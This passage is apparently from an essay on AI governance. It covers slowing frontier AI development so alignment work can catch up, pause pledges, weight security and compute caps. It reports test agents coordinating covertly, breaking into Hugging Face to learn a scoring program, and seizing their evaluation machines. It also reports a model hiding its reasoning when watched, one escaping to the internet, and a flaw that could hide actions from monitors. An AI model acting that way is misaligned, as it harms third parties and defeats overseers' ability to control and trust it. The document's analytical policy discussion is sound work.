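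In the dangerous case, narrow AI systems that do research are good enough to build a successor with broad abilities. That successor might be the first AI able to do the difficult alignment work, and also the first that people couldn't control. In the interview with Patel, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, people can't rely on narrow training to preserve the period when AI can help with alignment and people can still control it.

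Developers may also notice such a system late. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic said in the amended filing that when it had used AI to develop models, its staff hadn't recognised jumps in the models' capabilities until the models were finished. Outside checks also take time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which is most of one doubling period if capability doubles every 89 days. A company that plans to stop just before the useful period ends could pass that point before anyone has measured how close it is.

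## Slowing development to make time for the work

Developers can lengthen the useful period by slowing down during it, and most versions of deferral count on them to do so. Carlsmith outlines a strategy in which developers reach this period, stay in it as long as possible, and have the AI do an enormous amount of safety work. A company that chooses to stay there and use the AI's labour for safety gives up revenue.

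A slowdown does little good unless developers also assign people and computing power to safety. A company that gives safety 5% of its AI labour for eight months gets no more safety work done than one that gives it 20% for two months. Moving labour from capabilities research to safety also slows frontier development. But extra labour can't replace time for work that AI can't speed up, such as long training runs.

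Carlsmith also worries that the plan could give the people who adopt it an excuse for dangerous development, or make them complacent about how much work humans still have to do. A company that expects its next model to solve alignment can use that expectation to justify building the model.

### Whether to slow down early or late

Carlsmith's case for saving a slowdown until AI can help with research assumes that people will accept only a limited amount of delay. If companies and governments would accept six months in total, slowing down before AI can help much would give them six months of human research. Slowing down during a period when AI helpers work 20 times as fast as people could give them up to ten years' worth of research on tasks the helpers can speed up. Waiting until after that period would be riskier, because developers would then spend the extra time with systems that could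 overpower everyone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to the first well-known call for a pause, a March 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are very different, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

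The comparison with bacteria is overstated. In 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem, which came from OpenAI researchers who studied it in 2023 using models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But Amodei is probably right that researchers would learn much more from six months now than they would have from six months in 2023.

Carlsmith also gives reasons against waiting. Slowing down early may make later restraint easier, because people get practice at coordinating, build the necessary infrastructure and make further restrictions more politically feasible. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards destruction while promising to stop at the last second, since by then the race has its own momentum. He concludes that there is no decisive argument for delaying restraint until AI can help.

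The two sides would have to disagree about how much an early slowdown raises the chance of a later one. Suppose developers have saved six months for a later slowdown, and there is a 20% chance that they will really take them. The expected slowdown is 1.2 months. If they use two of the months now, the expected later slowdown is longer than 1.2 months only if the chance of taking the remaining four rises above 30%. An early slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about alignment from it, provided that it made a later one more than 1.5 times as likely.

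There is some evidence that the tools for slowing AI development won't be built without deliberate effort. In July 2026, three years after the call for a pause, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it gained no time for safety work.

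### Why theft could make a later slowdown useless

Paul Christiano argues that developers have to slow down now if they want to be able to slow down later. In a November 2026 interview with Patel, he said the labs should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets.

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do most AI research, sees signs that it is misaligned, and stops to investigate. If a foreign government steals the model, the company loses its lead and enters a close race with a rival that may be even less able to use the model safely. Stopping would then let the rival get ahead, so the company is under pressure to continue even if its own systems are going wrong. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful model would leak or be stolen during such a delay.

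Thieves could also steal the techniques for building the model, which are much easier to carry away than a huge file of weights, and use them on their own chips. One advantage of pausing research as well as deployment is that thieves can't steal algorithms nobody has discovered.

Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong. In his Hinton Lectures, organised by the AI Safety Foundation, he argued that people should probably slow down until their security, governance and risk management are good enough for them to brake when necessary. He estimated that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would give roughly even odds of an AI takeover. He expects developers to be more careful, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high. He also recommends transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and wants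 work on them to start immediately.

Carlsmith thinks restraint does the most good once AI can help with alignment work. Christiano's point is compatible with this view, since he argues that a company with poor security won't be able to slow down at that stage.

If a pause must continue until no government could steal anything from the laboratories, it might last for years. According to notes on the interview by thezvi (2026), protecting a model from a government seems impossible once it runs on the big cloud providers' machines around the world. A model that stays inside the company has a better chance, especially if it helps to protect itself, though even this would be difficult. A more practical version of the argument is that capability should never get ahead of security, so a company should keep its strongest models internal until it can protect them.

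### Promises of computing power and promises to pause

OpenAI's superalignment team is the clearest test of whether a company will give safety the resources it has promised. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but the team never received that share, according to Fortune's sources. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

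Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount it promised would have been a smaller share of its computing power each year. If the company's computing power had doubled annually, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been just over 1% of the total four years later. The announcement also gave outsiders no way to check whether the team was getting its share. For a developer to rely on such a promise when deferring alignment problems, the promised share would have to grow with the company's total computing power, and someone independent would have to check that the team received it.

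Promises to pause have been no more reliable. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but it dropped that unconditional pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

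According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI had already made a similar exception in 2025, when it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Each company has a reason for its exception, since stopping alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the exceptions apply in a close race, when people are most likely to need time for alignment work.

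### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

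The agents also took control of the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take complete control. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

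OpenAI responded with the first of several pauses. In August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez reports that the company used the delay to tighten security and test its new model, Astra, which was extremely good at hacking.

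The time went to safety work, but the tests didn't establish that Astra was safe. The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. If a pause has a fixed end, researchers may discover that they need more time and not get it.

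In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

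This is a good example of AI doing safety work during a pause, although the work was containment rather than alignment. Better containment lengthens the useful period but doesn't give the AI better goals.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it had restricted the systems that might have been most useful for alignment research. If a developer pauses because it can't contain its models, it can't use them freely for that research during the pause.

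Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei wrote his September essay partly in response to the break-in and partly because he had seen progress speed up since the summer. He proposed that developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training altogether. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its own staff's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.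 Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, which gave outsiders a better view but did not give safety work more time.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026; Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

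Anthropic says it is using much of the delay for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic says it will extend the delay if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

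Another of its measures is closer to what deferral needs. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try not using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company can still use the model for safety and security work if it considers the model safe to use internally. During those two weeks, the newest model can help safety work catch up with capabilities research without speeding up that research too.

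Two weeks is very short, though. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 89 to about 120 days, 14 days is about an eighth to a sixth of a doubling. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly half to all of a doubling. Some safety research also makes models more useful, and Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the company has done enough. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The post argues that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on other schedules, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November.

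Outside evaluators could help settle such doubts if they had enough access. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the laboratories are doing something useful by letting evaluators in but aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and people could raise the limits as they became more confident in the safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. According to People Matters' *OpenAI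 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal followed an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for shared measures of progress.

These thresholds could give people the time they need without anyone having to guess in advance how many months that is. So far they are only a proposal, and they would need a reliable measure of capability. A model that predicts text slightly better may be much better at hacking, and further training can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

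### Allowing tools and banning autonomous general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more lasting restriction in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely good at its task without being general or autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would let people build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, with stricter rules for riskier tools. He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above human level, at least until people know how to control them.

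To enforce this, he would have governments track large amounts of computing power and cap how much anyone can use to train or run a single system. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which makes computing power easier to regulate than software. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be liable for harm even if they hadn't been negligent.

If the restriction worked, it would help deferral a great deal, because people could use powerful tools for alignment research for as long as they needed instead of rushing to finish before an agent became uncontrollable. This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind in 2011, with the addition of a law to enforce it.

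The law might also ban the AI helpers that AI companies now rely on. An automated researcher that chooses its own experiments, writes the code and works alone for days needs a lot of all three properties. Without such researchers, people would have to do more of the work. That would be slower, but the delay might not matter if the ban held. Regulators could instead exempt research agents in secure laboratories, but that would bring back much of the danger, because those agents could also be used to build more capable ones.

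Enforcement is difficult because a short program can turn a general tool into an agent, so regulators would have to control how people use a model as well as how developers train it. Caps on computing power also become weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, after five years a fixed cap allows a model that would have needed about 100 times the cap when it was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, or stop algorithms from improving, as Christiano proposes for other reasons.

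Competition makes a ban on agents harder still, because agents do more of the work that customers want. A country that allowed them could gain an advantage over one that didn't, so each government would want proof that the others were enforcing the ban. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help by designing chip-monitoring systems and inspections that protect trade secrets. But someone would have to develop these before the ban could depend on them, and governments would still have to agree to use them.

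### The case against slowing down

The US government rejects a deliberate slowdown. In September 2026, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. According to the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk*, he called the whole campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy.

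Trump's administration does accept some safety measures. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the government has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. These measures might reveal a dangerous system sooner, but they wouldn't give anyone more time to make it safe.

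One reason to oppose a slowdown is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, illustrates the harm of delay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour among the benefits that faster progress could bring. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using existing models, and finding new uses for them, while developers stopped building more powerful ones. People would then lose less by waiting, but some cures may still depend on abilities that current models lack.

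Another reason is competition from China, whose models Amodei estimates are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, Mathur reports. If only American companies paused, and did so for longer than that, they could lose their whole lead. This is one of Amodei's reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" even though he wants to slow down. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

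thezvi objects that the argument about China counts only against a pause that China doesn't join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

Some people who doubt the case for a slowdown still want governments to prepare for one. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues add that governments might regulate badly, so they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm.

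If automated research does become dangerous, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The resources moved to safety would give AI helpers more of the labour and computing power they need, while most other uses of AI could continue. They would also try to extend the American lead over China so that the United States could be careful later. A longer lead could give a cautious developer more time, but only if the developer used it to slow down. Faster American progress could also bring the dangerous systems closer in the meantime.
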